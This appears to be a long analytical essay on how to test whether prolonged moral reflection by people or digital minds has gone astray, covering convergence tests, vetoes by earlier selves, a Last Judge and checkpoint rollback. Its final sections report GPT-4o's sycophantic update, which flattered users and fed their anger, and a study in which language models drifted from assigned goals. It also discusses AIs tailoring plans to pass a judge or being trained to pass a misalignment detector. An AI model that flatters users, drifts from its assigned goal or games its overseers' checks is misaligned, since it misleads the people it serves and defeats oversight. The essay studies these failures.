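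According to *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012), order affects judgments only of acts that people normally accept, and only when those acts come right after one that people reject. Troop and Lagnado found an exception in a case about shipwrecked sailors who killed and ate an apprentice. Participants judged the sailors more harshly if they had first read about a crew that drew lots to choose the victim, so comparing two cases can make judgments of them differ more as well as less. A break between cases might reduce order effects. *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* reports no order effect when an unrelated question separated two trolley cases, though the experiment did not compare this with having no break.

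Some of these shifts might be good reasoning. The philosophers Kumar and Campbell cite order effects as evidence that people revise their moral opinions to make them consistent, an interpretation that *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* questions. Even if Kumar and Campbell are right, requiring consistency would not remove the problem. Someone can treat Push and Switch alike by condemning both or by accepting both, and their choice may depend on which case they happened to see first.

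### Spread and muddle

Yudkowsky's CEV proposal includes a rule for cases where people's predicted wishes do not settle a question. He calls unpredictability in those wishes "spread". For example, you might have a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can work out in advance. He calls self-contradiction "muddle". For example, you might not want a banana if you had one, but complain indignantly if you had none.

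Spread among real runs would appear as different answers to the same question. For example, sixty runs might end in favor of settling other galaxies and forty in favor of leaving them empty. Muddle could appear within a single run, if the Quakers decided that it would be unforgivable either to settle the galaxies or to leave them empty. More runs would give a more precise measure of the spread but would not resolve the Quakers' contradiction.

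Where spread is high, Yudkowsky wants the AI to keep options open and wait for people to decide. If spread and muddle together become too great, the AI should leave the problem pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to predict, he wants the attempt to "fail visibly and safely".

He also asks for less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that people's distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. That may be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. A strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might also outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. The organizers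 could likewise set different thresholds for blocking and approving an action, such as letting 20 of 100 runs block the settlement of a galaxy but requiring 95 to approve it.

Waiting is safe only while the options stay open. If a rival is about to launch its own ships, an AI that suspends itself lets the rival decide. The rule also detects a problem only if the runs disagree or contradict themselves, and they may do neither if they have all fallen into the same trap.

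### How far agreement should raise confidence

Suppose the organizers think there is a 50 percent chance that their reflection is sound, and that sound runs would agree 80 percent of the time. Out of 200 such projects, 100 would be sound, and 80 of those would end in agreement. If a shared bias would make unsound runs agree 60 percent of the time, another 60 projects would end in agreement. Of these 140 projects, 80 are sound, so agreement raises the organizers' confidence from 50 to 57 percent. If unsound runs would agree only 5 percent of the time, 80 of the 85 projects that ended in agreement would be sound, and the organizers' confidence would rise to 94 percent.

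A figure as high as 60 percent is plausible, since Kim and colleagues found that AI models' wrong answers matched about that often. The organizers could estimate the figure for their own runs by giving them hard questions with known answers and counting how often the wrong answers match. They could also plant a persuasive but faulty argument in some trial runs and see how many accept it. Either method would be only a rough guide to ethical questions, where shared biases may be stronger.

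The assumption that sound runs agree 80 percent of the time matters just as much. Suppose instead that sound reflection usually leads people to different conclusions, so that sound runs agree only 10 percent of the time. If unsound runs agree 5 percent of the time, disagreement lowers the organizers' confidence only from 50 to 49 percent. If unsound runs agree 60 percent of the time, agreement is evidence that the reflection was unsound, because only 10 of the 70 projects that end in agreement are sound. The organizers therefore can't interpret the test until they have some view on whether sound reflection should converge.

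### Whether sound reflection should converge

Carlsmith suspects that the values people reach through reflection depend a good deal on where they start and what happens along the way. In his example, you meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics, so you move to Delaware with her, read Seneca and start spending time with libertarians. If you had met someone else, you might have formed different values. The difference might remain even if you eventually read everything. Your choice of reflection method might also depend on the weather or what you ate for breakfast.

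He also finds no natural stopping point. If ten copies of him thinking for a thousand years would give a good answer, a hundred copies thinking for a billion years would seem to give a better one, and he compares the exercise to a contest to name the largest number. Because the organizers could always improve on their process, a stopping rule has to weigh the drawbacks of further thought against the risk of error.

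But Carlsmith expects partial agreement. Hardly any plausible idealized version of him would want to eat as many bricks as possible or spend its resources torturing cats. People who can't agree on a voting system can still unanimously reject one under which everyone loses horribly. Partial agreement fits Yudkowsky's asymmetry well, because it can rule out terrible options without choosing a best one.

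In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that partial agreement would not be enough to reach a nearly ideal future. People now agree about health and wealth largely because both are useful for almost any goal. Once technology provides plenty of both, someone who values pleasure and someone who values getting what one wants may favor very different lives. They might agree on many improvements before reaching a point where the best future for one rules out the best future for the other.

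If anti-realism is true, Moorhouse and MacAskill see little that would make people agree after the fork. Even two people who want only to maximize happiness must decide what happiness is, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill call these choices "free parameters". If there were only three, with ten possible answers each, two people choosing independently and at random would agree on all three one time in a thousand.

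A realist can reply that these questions have correct answers, and that people disagree because the questions are hard. Some moral disputes are really about facts, such as what would happen if a country legalized euthanasia. Others come from mistakes that people would admit if someone pointed them out. The rest may be too hard for human brains. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Bostrom, who compares the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy at all. If that is right, centuries of human disagreement are weak evidence about what much better reasoners would conclude. Mathematicians from very different cultures accept the same theorems, and superintelligent advisers might bring similar agreement to ethics.

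Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that moral realism makes shared moral beliefs more likely. Much of their remaining doubt is about motivation, since people might avoid learning an unwelcome moral truth, or learn it and ignore it. That is a serious obstacle to a good future, but less of one for a convergence test, which compares the runs' conclusions whether or not anyone acts on them. Runs whose members avoided learning unwelcome truths would still spoil the test.

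The comparison with mathematics is the weakest part of the reply. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, but nobody has an equivalent method for ethics. Carlsmith asks why human beliefs should match moral facts that lie outside the natural world, and thinks realists have basically no answer except that mathematics may face the same puzzle. Dai, who thinks such answers may be beyond present humans, considers the lack of an answer weak evidence against realism.

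The spread of liberal values doesn't settle the matter either. It might reflect moral insight, but Forethought offers other explanations. Industrial economies may favor such values, or countries may have conformed to make trade easier and war less likely. If China had industrialized first, the world might have converged on less individualistic values.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest a version of the dispute that people could in principle test. If aliens and AIs reached the same moral views as humans from very different starting points, that would support moral realism. Shared psychology could explain agreement among humans alone. Current AI models would be poor subjects for this test because they learn from human writing.

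### Agreement on a trap and disagreement that lasts

Carlsmith imagines an idea so powerful that it takes over every version of him on the way to full knowledge, whatever precautions he takes, yet is somehow wrong. Runs of reflection captured by such an idea would pass all four tests, because they would reach the same answer across starting points, orders and methods, and that answer would never change. Every version of him would also approve of the conclusion, but this would add no evidence that it is right.

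The organizers' best chance of noticing that agreement depends on a single idea would be to keep that idea away from some of the runs. If those runs reached the same conclusion through other arguments, this would be better evidence than a hundred more runs persuaded by the idea. If none of them came near the conclusion, the organizers would know that the agreement depended on the idea, though it might still be a great discovery. They would have to recognize the idea before every run had been exposed to it.

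The opposite error is to treat every lasting disagreement as a failure. Suppose the Quakers and the philosophers agree on all the facts, and each group can state the other's case to the other's satisfaction, but they still disagree about how much bliss is worth giving up for wisdom. If the rules require unanimity, the reflection may never end. The organizers would also have a reason to favor whatever methods produce agreement fastest, including pressure on dissenters.

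A better stopping rule would let the organizers record a settled disagreement when each side's answer is stable, the facts are no longer in dispute and new arguments have stopped changing minds. The two groups could then trade or divide resources. But the organizers could declare a disagreement settled too soon. In 1800 they might have found slave owners and abolitionists equally firm and recorded a reasonable difference of opinion. Requiring each side to summarize the other's case would have helped only if enslaved people had been among those judging the summaries.

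## Endorsement tests and vetoes by earlier selves

Once an idea has taken hold in every run of a reflection, comparing the runs may not expose it, because no one still doubts it. The people who started the reflection had not yet encountered the idea, so their opinion could serve as a check. Suppose Nadia, a digital mind, begins by thinking that parents should put their own children far ahead of strangers, and a century later thinks that everyone's children deserve equal care. In an endorsement test, the organizers would ask an earlier or less changed version of Nadia whether she accepts the change.

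One safeguard is to ask Nadia every evening whether she is content to let tomorrow's Nadia, who will have read one more book, carry on in her place. Another is to save a copy of her on the first day, wake a fresh duplicate of it once a year, explain what Nadia now believes, and ask whether the duplicate agrees. A third is to show her conclusions to an outsider who took no part in the reflection, and let that person accept or reject them.

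### Asking the last self or the original one

The evening question is a chained test, because each self judges only the next one. Christiano hopes people can improve their judgment this way, in very small steps that each self approves. People are fairly good at judging someone almost identical to themselves, and much worse at judging a stranger from a thousand years in the future.

With Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, he applies the idea to AI in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows. In their proposal, an AI would work out how a person would judge only the next 24 hours, and whom that person would want to make decisions afterwards. By default this would be a slightly later version of the same person, but someone who was dying, or who knew somebody wiser, could choose someone else. After enough handovers, the person in charge might understand questions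 that nobody can answer today, such as whether an alien form of life matters morally.

However, small approved changes can add up to a large one. Suppose each self accepts a change in her values of up to one unit on an imaginary scale, and Nadia's values move 0.9 units at a time in the same direction. Twenty such steps would all pass a chained test, and she would end up 18 units from where she began. The yearly question is an anchored test, because the original Nadia answers every time. She would accept the first step but reject the second, which would bring the total change to 1.8 units.

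If the steps pointed in random directions, they would partly cancel, and Nadia would typically end up about four units away (0.9 × √20 ≈ 4.0). But she might also become more tolerant. If each self accepted 10 percent more change than the last, and each step was as large as that self would accept, twenty steps would add up to about 57 units.

In *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013), Stuart Armstrong imagines a chain of his future selves. He starts by wanting to be more altruistic toward other people, and his next self gives more weight to animals. Later selves cannot find a clear line between sentient creatures and other living things, or between living things and beautiful objects, until one of them values everything that exists. The seventh Armstrong notices that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks, so he decides to wipe out all life and preserve what remains in permanent stasis.

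Yudkowsky replied with an imaginary conversation in which he shows this story to an AI as an example of what not to do. The AI asks him to identify the first forbidden step and state a general rule against it. Readers disagreed about which step that was. One blamed the first, because "more altruism" was too vague a goal, and another blamed the last, because the earlier ones at least had reasons. An anchored test avoids the question, because the original Armstrong can reject the destruction of all life without knowing where the reasoning went wrong. One commenter suggested keeping the original around and making the next Armstrong make his case to him before going any further.

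The later self will often be cleverer, so this plea could turn into manipulation. When one reader proposed simulating an argument between the original Armstrong and the seventh, another asked how the AI would tell whether the original had been convinced or hypnotized. The organizers could also let an opponent of the change speak, and they could start every hearing with a fresh copy of the original so that earlier hearings would not wear him down.

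An anchored test also limits how much anyone can learn. If the original Nadia rejects everything more than one unit away, a century of thought may change her views no more than one good book would. As a compromise, a commenter on Armstrong's essay proposed limiting the chain between a person and their idealized self to two or three links, which would let Nadia move up to three units. But the commenter would also let the self at the end of the chain change the limit, and a self who had drifted might raise it.

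### Gandhi's fence

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the writer Scott Alexander imagines Gandhi setting a limit in advance. Gandhi would refuse a pill that turned him into a murderer, even for $1 million. But he would accept the same money for a pill that reduced his reluctance to kill by only 1 percent, because he could give the money to charity and perhaps save lives, and he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone.

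Now suppose that every version of Gandhi is comfortable with becoming 5 percent more murderous, but no more. The original Gandhi plans to stop after five pills. But after five pills he has only 95 percent of his original reluctance to murder, and he sees little harm in taking five more. This continues until he is murdering people. If Gandhi foresees that each later self will reason as he does, he should expect that taking even one pill will lead to taking them all.

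Gandhi could refuse the first pill, but he would give up $5 million for his charities to avoid a change that he considers harmless. Alexander suggests that he instead build a fence by swearing to stop at five pills, or by giving his most valuable possessions to a friend with orders to destroy them if he takes a sixth. The limit is somewhat arbitrary, but once he has committed to it, taking a sixth pill means abandoning the only line he could expect his later selves to respect. After five pills, Gandhi will want to move the fence to ten, so the friend must ignore his new instructions.

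Nadia would find it harder to build a fence. Gandhi can count his pills and knows what each one does, but Nadia reads thousands of books and cannot predict how much each one will change her. She could fence off conclusions instead, for example by telling the organizers to stop if she ever decides that torture is harmless. This would protect her only against errors she could imagine at the start, and nobody would have thought to forbid Armstrong's concern for rocks.

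### Warnings from distant selves

Earlier selves can judge a change only if someone can explain it to them. Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain a predicted wish to the person's present self, and how uncertain the steps of the prediction are. When Fred wants a diamond but asks for the wrong box, the distance is short, because he would change his mind as soon as he learned where the diamond was. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the predicted wish became obvious to him. At long distance, he would find the predicted wish "blankly incomprehensible".

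In one of Yudkowsky's examples of medium distance, Fred wants to kill Steve. Fred says this is because Steve hurts people, but the real reason is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he became that person, he would be horrified by his old plan. Yudkowsky therefore does not count the murder as something Fred would want on reflection.

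He would not give ordinary people the same freedom to overrule Fred. They predict one another badly and are too eager to interfere in other people's lives for those people's own good. If Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his answer.

The CEV proposal already required less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky added that as future selves become more distant from people today, their power to command should shrink faster than their power to warn. Future selves too strange for anyone today to understand should have a strong power to stop people from doing something they will regret, but very little power to order them to do anything. If Nadia's distant self wrongly warns people not to cut down a forest, they can usually cut it down later, but they may never get the forest back if she wrongly orders them to replace it with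 an incomprehensible machine.

A series of warnings can amount to a command, though. If there are a hundred possible futures, warnings against 99 of them leave people no choice. Yudkowsky's rule partly addresses this by requiring more agreement for warnings that exclude a wider range of futures. But even a narrow warning can be disastrous if it stops people from using a vaccine.

Within two days of writing down these rules, Yudkowsky decided they probably did not belong in the AI's initial design. They might make it too hard for humanity to escape the programmers' mistakes, since every large improvement would need unusually wide agreement. He came to see them as possible rules for the society people might choose to live in afterwards.

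He would consider entrusting the world to selves he could not understand, but he "would want there to be a comprehensible reason". Nadia might have such a reason if a nearer self, whose thinking she could follow, had examined the distant self and trusted it. This would again be a chained test, but with few enough links that she could examine each one herself.

### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky also considers a single check at the end. Before irrevocably setting their AI in motion, the programmers could appoint a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. That answer is one bit of information, enough to stop the project but not to redesign the future. Ten such answers could single out any one of 1,024 futures (2^10).

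The programmers would have to keep the AI from adjusting its plan just enough to satisfy the judge. Even then, the judge would make mistakes. Suppose one plan in ten would lead to a terrible future. The judge rejects nine in ten of the terrible plans, but also three in ten of the good ones because they look shocking. Out of 100 plans, the judge will approve 63 good ones and one terrible one, so the risk of following a terrible plan falls from 10 percent to less than 2 percent. But 27 of the 36 rejections will be mistakes.

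Some plans would be hard for anyone to judge. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that gives each person what their own mind implies they want. A six-month-old baby's mind contains no wish to become an adult human, so the AI might help the baby grow into a kind of super-infant. The judge would see weeping parents and read wise-sounding philosophical justifications. Yudkowsky thinks it would be a mistake to follow the philosophy that far, but he admits that if he answered ten such questions, he would get some wrong.

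His general rule is to trust nothing until you have seen it work better than you do. If an AI became much better than its programmers at checking whether AIs work sensibly, it might not need a human judge. He also worries that people who see the outcome will be tempted to change it. For example, if terrorists who hoped for the triumph of Islam were building the AI, he would not want them to discover that everyone would end up an atheist.

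### Whether the past should have a veto

Yudkowsky asks how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to America in 2000. Abolitionists might have been glad that slavery was gone. Other white Americans would have been outraged that the federal government had forced abolition on every state, and even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage. Some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to this. Yudkowsky expects even the best future to contain something that would horrify people today, because its morality will have improved on theirs.

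This is a serious objection to judging by first impressions. Visitors from 1800 might see things differently after living for a few years among the people who had shocked them, although by then they would no longer be typical of 1800. The verdict would also depend on who the visitors were. About one American in six was enslaved in 1800, and a panel that included enslaved people would have viewed abolition very differently.

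The organizers could also restrict the veto to outcomes such as mass killing or a permanent loss of freedom, and let earlier selves delay other changes but not block them. This rule would have stopped the seventh Armstrong without giving the people of 1800 a permanent veto over marriage. But delays can also do great harm. If slaveholders had used this power to postpone abolition by ten years, millions of people would have spent those years in slavery.

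A commenter on Armstrong's essay compares him to children who foresee that they will care more about work and less about play. The children might call this "the problem of growing up" and try to prevent it. Another commenter imagines an eighteenth-century white man who refuses to give black people rights because women would be next. On this view, the original Armstrong should not reject a conclusion until he has followed every argument that led to it. Armstrong's essay takes the opposite view, that he need not respect the seventh Armstrong's values merely because they grew out of his own, since torture could probably make him accept any values, and those would have grown out of his own too.

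The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a different difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Suppose you could become a vampire. All your friends who have done it say it is wonderful, and that no human could understand what it is like. You can't find out without becoming one, and becoming one will change what you care about, so you can't decide by imagining how much your present self would enjoy it. Paul thinks having a first child is like this for many people. She suggests you can still choose rationally by asking whether you want to discover what the new life is like.

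Paul's argument weakens the earlier self's authority to approve as well as to refuse. It applies best to questions whose answers depend on experience, such as how much bliss matters compared with friendship. The original Nadia can see that a plan would kill everyone without becoming someone else, so she can still judge whether a plan would be disastrous.

### Selves who approve of whatever made them

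If becoming a vampire makes people love being vampires, they will approve of the change whether or not it was good for them, which weakens their testimony. Carlsmith makes the same point about any process that is supposed to produce a person's idealized self. Someone who brainwashed you into wanting only paperclips could also make you regard the brainwashing as a moral awakening, because it led you to make paperclips, which you would now consider the right thing to do.

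A later self's approval is therefore weak evidence, but disapproval can be more informative. Suppose that 95 percent of people who go through a sound process approve of it afterward, and 90 percent of people who go through an unsound one do too. If the organizers start out 50 percent confident that the process was sound, approval raises their confidence only to 51 percent, while disapproval lowers it to 33 percent. The main reason to ask the later Nadia is that she might disapprove.

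Christiano worries that under his chain of handovers, a later self who discovers an early mistake might keep quiet about it. If she admits it, the AI may choose a different course of events, in which she never exists.

Armstrong suggests another warning sign: people end up with one of a few final value systems wherever they start. In that case, the process seems to determine the result more than the person does. A commenter replied that this could also mean objective morality exists. Armstrong answered that if ten trillion starting points led to a thousand final value systems, moral realism would be wrong and the process clearly flawed. Another reader saw no flaw, since there may be far fewer satisfactory endpoints than starting points. The organizers could learn more by changing the process, for example by reordering the arguments. If that produced a different set of final value systems,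 the process would be the more likely cause.

The LessWrong essay *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* applies a similar criticism to a judge who is an improved version of a real person. Suppose the designers misunderstand what a human mind is, so their procedure produces something that isn't really an improved version of the person. This being is clever enough to understand the mistake. Because it knows it did not come from a human, it feels it has no right to block a human project, so it approves a terrible plan that the real person would have rejected if they had understood it.

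The designers might try to prevent this by requiring judges to approve of the procedure that created them, but this could make the problem worse. If the same hidden flaw affects both the judge and the AI's goal, a judge who notices it will disapprove of the procedure and be eliminated, leaving one who cannot see the flaw. The requirement would also favor judges who approve of any procedure that produces them. A real person might reject a procedure that favored such judges, yet end up represented by one.

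An ordinary human judge, like the one Yudkowsky seems to have had in mind, would be unaffected by errors in the improvement procedure but might not understand the outcome. The designers could require approval from both this judge and two improved judges, created by procedures that rest on different assumptions. They could test all the judges on deliberately flawed plans. They could also choose the human judge from the project's critics, since anyone who joined the project has probably missed the same flaws as its designers.

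People could also defeat the veto without fooling the judge. Reckless designers could remove the switch because they are sure their goal is right. More careful ones might disable it after several refusals, especially if they thought it was faulty and a rival was about to launch something worse. The LessWrong essay compares the judge to a seatbelt, which becomes dangerous if a driver thinks it makes crashes harmless. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal, recommends CEV only to builders who are already extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated goals, and having a Last Judge does not replace that confidence.

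Whoever judges the reflection also has to be checked. Carlsmith imagines an endless army of copies of himself, in which each copy needs its supervisors' approval before it can move, and those supervisors need approval from their own. He thinks any stopping point is arbitrary, so no particular set of checkers can define what he ought to value. A practical process, however, only needs to be better than the alternatives.

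The benefit of further checking may run out quickly. Suppose that each round misses a tenth of the mistakes it could catch, and that one mistake in a hundred is invisible to every checker of this kind. Then about 11 percent of mistakes survive one round, 2 percent survive two, and 1.1 percent survive three. Another round would catch almost nothing more, and the organizers would do better to find a different kind of checker.

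### Binding a later self

An endorsement test needs someone to enforce the answer, since the later self may want to ignore it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her. If he loses his ideals, he wants her to think of him as having ceased to exist.

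In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. Parfit suggests that she might feel bound by her promise to the young man, and that the older man cannot release her from it. But what she should do depends largely on why he changed his mind. If he has simply grown fond of being rich, the young man would want her to refuse. If he has learned that a corrupt official will seize the land from the peasants, the young man would probably have changed the plan himself. She could carry out an anchored test in her imagination by asking what the young man would have said if he had known about the official.

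Philosophers have debated a real version of this problem in medicine. Ronald Dworkin's *Life's Dominion* (1993) discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed very happy, enjoying peanut-butter-and-jelly sandwiches and carrying a book whose pages she read in no particular order. Dworkin asks what doctors should do if, while still healthy, she had signed an advance directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness. He thinks they should respect it, because the earlier Margo had a view about what would make her whole life go well and the later Margo can no longer form one.

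The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagrees. She argues that people who sign such directives may not understand what dementia will be like for them, and that they lose the chance to revise their choice as they learn more. The doctors would be letting a contented woman die for values she no longer holds. Dresser would give more weight to the patient's current interests.

Neither argument gives the original Nadia much authority over a later self who can think as well as she can. Dworkin's depends on the later Margo being unable to judge her life as a whole, but the later Nadia may be better at this than the original. His reasoning would support a veto by the original Nadia only if the reflection had damaged her later judgment, for example through a drug or a trap that left her unable to consider objections. Dresser's worry about ignorance is even stronger here, because doctors can at least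 describe dementia to a patient, while nobody can tell Nadia what she will conclude before she has reflected.

Psychiatric patients sometimes bind themselves in a more limited way, through a "Ulysses contract". While well, someone with bipolar disorder can ask doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. The name comes from the Greek myth in which Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas, so that he could hear the Sirens' song without being lured to his death. Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) analyzed the views of 565 people in Britain who said they had the disorder, and 82 percent supported the idea. Most supporters explained that their thinking became distorted when they were ill.

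This is good evidence that many people want to bind their later selves when they expect their judgment to fail, but it does not show that the contracts work or that people remain glad they signed them. Patients who had no such contract often disagree with compulsory treatment even in hindsight. Stefan Priebe and colleagues (2009) interviewed people whom English hospitals had admitted against their will, and a year later only 40 percent thought the admission had been justified.

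People with bipolar disorder also have an advantage over Nadia because they usually recover, remember something of the episode, and can compare both states before deciding whether to renew the contract. Nadia's values may move in one direction for a century without returning. Maya's plan to switch off her implant for one month every year would give her something closer to a recovery, because she could review her promises with a mind much like the one she had when she made them.

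## Saving checkpoints and rolling back

Maya keeps her memories when she switches off her implant, but a digital mind such as Nadia could return completely to how she was before, because her entire state is a file. Programmers already save checkpoints of ordinary software, which are copies of a program's state at one moment, and roll back to them if something goes wrong. Rolling back can undo any change to Nadia's mind, whatever caused it, but only if somebody notices the change and judges it correctly.

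### One cycle, step by step

Suppose the organizers save a checkpoint of Nadia on the first day of every year as she reflects. They give her the same questionnaire each month and watch how she treats people who disagree with her. They can also inspect her software for unusual activity, such as a much stronger response to flattery. In the sixty-fourth year, she stops answering her friends' letters and calls everyone who doubts her corrupt. The organizers pause her and decide something has gone wrong.

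People who decide to roll back then have to choose a checkpoint. Last year's may already contain the flaw, which could have appeared decades before anyone noticed. If the flaw persists once it appears, and a test can detect it in a saved copy, they can use binary search to find the first flawed checkpoint. They test a copy from the middle of the period, then one from the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Each test halves the number of candidates, so six tests are enough for 64 checkpoints. They then restore the checkpoint just before the first flawed one.

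Finally, they decide what to tell the restored Nadia about the abandoned branch, the years she no longer remembers. If they tell her nothing and recreate her circumstances exactly, she may make the same mistake again. So they need to warn her or change something, such as her reading or her companions.

### Shulman's loyal copies and Hanson's ems

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) gives an early account of resetting minds to stop their values from changing. An employer could save an emulated worker at their most alert, make a fresh copy for each short task, and delete it afterwards. A government could use the same method to staff an army or a police force. It would put copies of one saved mind through psychological tests and staged situations to learn where their loyalties lay. Experience might still change a copy's values, so after a short period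 of work the government would replace it with a fresh copy of the same saved mind.

These resets happen on a schedule, so nobody has to detect drift. That suits a guard whose duties never change, but a weekly reset would stop Nadia from learning, which is her task. Shulman notes that the technique could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

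Resets can also protect secrets. Shulman imagines two countries that distrust each other sending joint teams of emulated inspectors to check a treaty. The inspectors may send only short public messages, and they regularly return to their saved states, so neither country has to fear that they will carry away its secrets. The explorers who examine risky value systems could likewise give a one-word verdict and then return to the state they were in before they read anything.

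In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes that people can copy emulated minds, which he calls ems, and run them at different speeds, but understand brains too poorly to reorganize them beyond a few tweaks. In that world, restoring an old copy of Nadia would be much easier than repairing the current one. Ems also fear mind theft. Someone who stole one of Nadia's checkpoints could try a million arguments on copies of her until one worked, then use it on the real Nadia, so every extra checkpoint would need guarding.

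### What people and institutions can do instead

Nobody can restore a human brain to an earlier state. A man who leaves a sect can move back to his home town and read his old diaries, but he will still remember the sect. Returning to old surroundings may undo part of a change, as it probably did for the Dallas participants whose new opinions faded after they went home.

Institutions can restore their earlier rules more easily than their members' earlier states of mind. When the English monarchy returned in 1660 after eleven years of republican rule, lawyers dated Charles II's reign from his father's execution in 1649 and treated the republic's laws as void, but people still remembered that a court had condemned a king. Biological humans engaged in a long reflection could keep archives of their earlier rules and arguments. They could also ask one community to stay out of the reflection and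 serve as a point of comparison, though that community would drift in its own way.

### Why trying again does not improve a weak test

Suppose that a share b of the runs that start from one of Nadia's checkpoints go bad. A test catches a share d of the bad runs and wrongly rejects a share f of the good ones. Whenever a run fails the test, the organizers restore the checkpoint and try again. The share of accepted runs that are bad is then

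b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)].

A test might catch 80 percent of bad runs and reject 10 percent of good ones. If half of all runs go bad, then out of 100 runs the test passes 10 bad ones and 45 good ones, so 18 percent of accepted runs are bad. If 90 percent go bad, it passes 18 bad runs and 9 good ones, so 67 percent of accepted runs are bad. Nobody knows how often reflection fails, so we can't tell whether such a test would be fairly reassuring or nearly useless.

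More attempts do not lower these figures. In the second case, the organizers will need about four attempts on average to get a run that passes, but that run has a two-thirds chance of being bad however many attempts it took. They could lower the risk by removing whatever makes so many runs fail, or by adding different tests. If each run had to pass two independent tests of this quality, 31 percent of accepted runs would be bad, and with three tests 9 percent would be. A single test would have to catch about 99.5 percent of bad runs to bring the figure below 5 percent.

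The bad runs that pass the test will also differ from the ones that fail. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 72 end in open fanaticism, 18 end in quiet indifference to other people, and 10 end well. A test that catches every fanatical Nadia but misses every indifferent one still catches 80 percent of bad runs. But indifference rises from 18 percent of all runs to about two thirds of the accepted ones. If the organizers save an indifferent Nadia as their next checkpoint, every later run will start from her, and the test will keep missing her indifference.

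Even so, the test has raised the chance of a good run from 10 to 33 percent. Matt MacDermott, in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, points out that this gain depends on using the test only to accept or reject. If developers train an AI to pass the test, they may learn nothing from a pass. Nadia's tutors could make the same mistake if they learned which lessons got her through the questionnaire and taught her those. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that training and testing are harder to separate, because ordinary training goals already contain many rough indicators of good behavior. It accepts that some indicators are better kept in reserve, since how well developers can measure the result depends on what they leave out of training. The organizers could likewise keep a few tests secret from everyone who influences Nadia's reflection.

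The organizers could also use rollback to choose Nadia's conclusions. If one run in ten would support their politics, and they restore her whenever she disagrees, they have a 90 percent chance of getting the answer they want within 22 attempts (1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90). The last Nadia would have reasoned honestly and would know nothing about the earlier runs. To prevent this, the organizers could publish their grounds for rollback and a limit on attempts before she begins, and let outsiders see every run they reject.

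### The withdrawal of GPT-4o's sycophantic update

The best-documented rollback of an AI's character happened in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

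Before release, the update did well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the new version felt slightly off, but the company trusted the positive results, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI thinks several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. One was training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The trial before release also relied partly on whether users liked the model, so a flattering model could do well in both training and testing.

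Rollback worked quickly here because the company had kept the old version and could compare it with the new one within days. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and restoring the model could not undo any decision that someone had made on its advice. This case was also easier than Nadia's because the harm followed a known update by a few days, whereas a slow change over sixty years would have no release date to trace it to.

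### Measuring drift in long interactions

Researchers have also measured whether AI systems drift without any change to their training. In Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), *Technical Report*, four language models each managed a simulated investment fund and were told either to maximize profit or to minimize carbon emissions. They then received news stories and emails that pressured them toward the other goal. A drift score of 0 meant no more drift than in a run without pressure, and 1 was the maximum. With simple instructions, the models told to maximize profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93 by the end, and those told to minimize emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. More forceful instructions greatly reduced the drift.

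In a harder version, the models had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. Most drifted further the longer they had spent on the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed almost perfectly on course for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of trading. The models failed more often by keeping stocks they should have sold than by buying the wrong ones. A monitor who watches only for harmful actions could miss this kind of drift. For example, Nadia might never hurt anyone but stop visiting a sick friend.

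Arike and colleagues suspected that the models were copying their own earlier behavior. When they replaced a model's past replies with random text, the model drifted more as the amount of random text grew, although most of the correlations behind the copying explanation were not statistically significant. They also asked each model at the end what its goal was, and the models that had drifted most were the most likely to name the wrong one. Asking a mind about its goal may therefore reveal some drift, at least if it has no reason to hide it.

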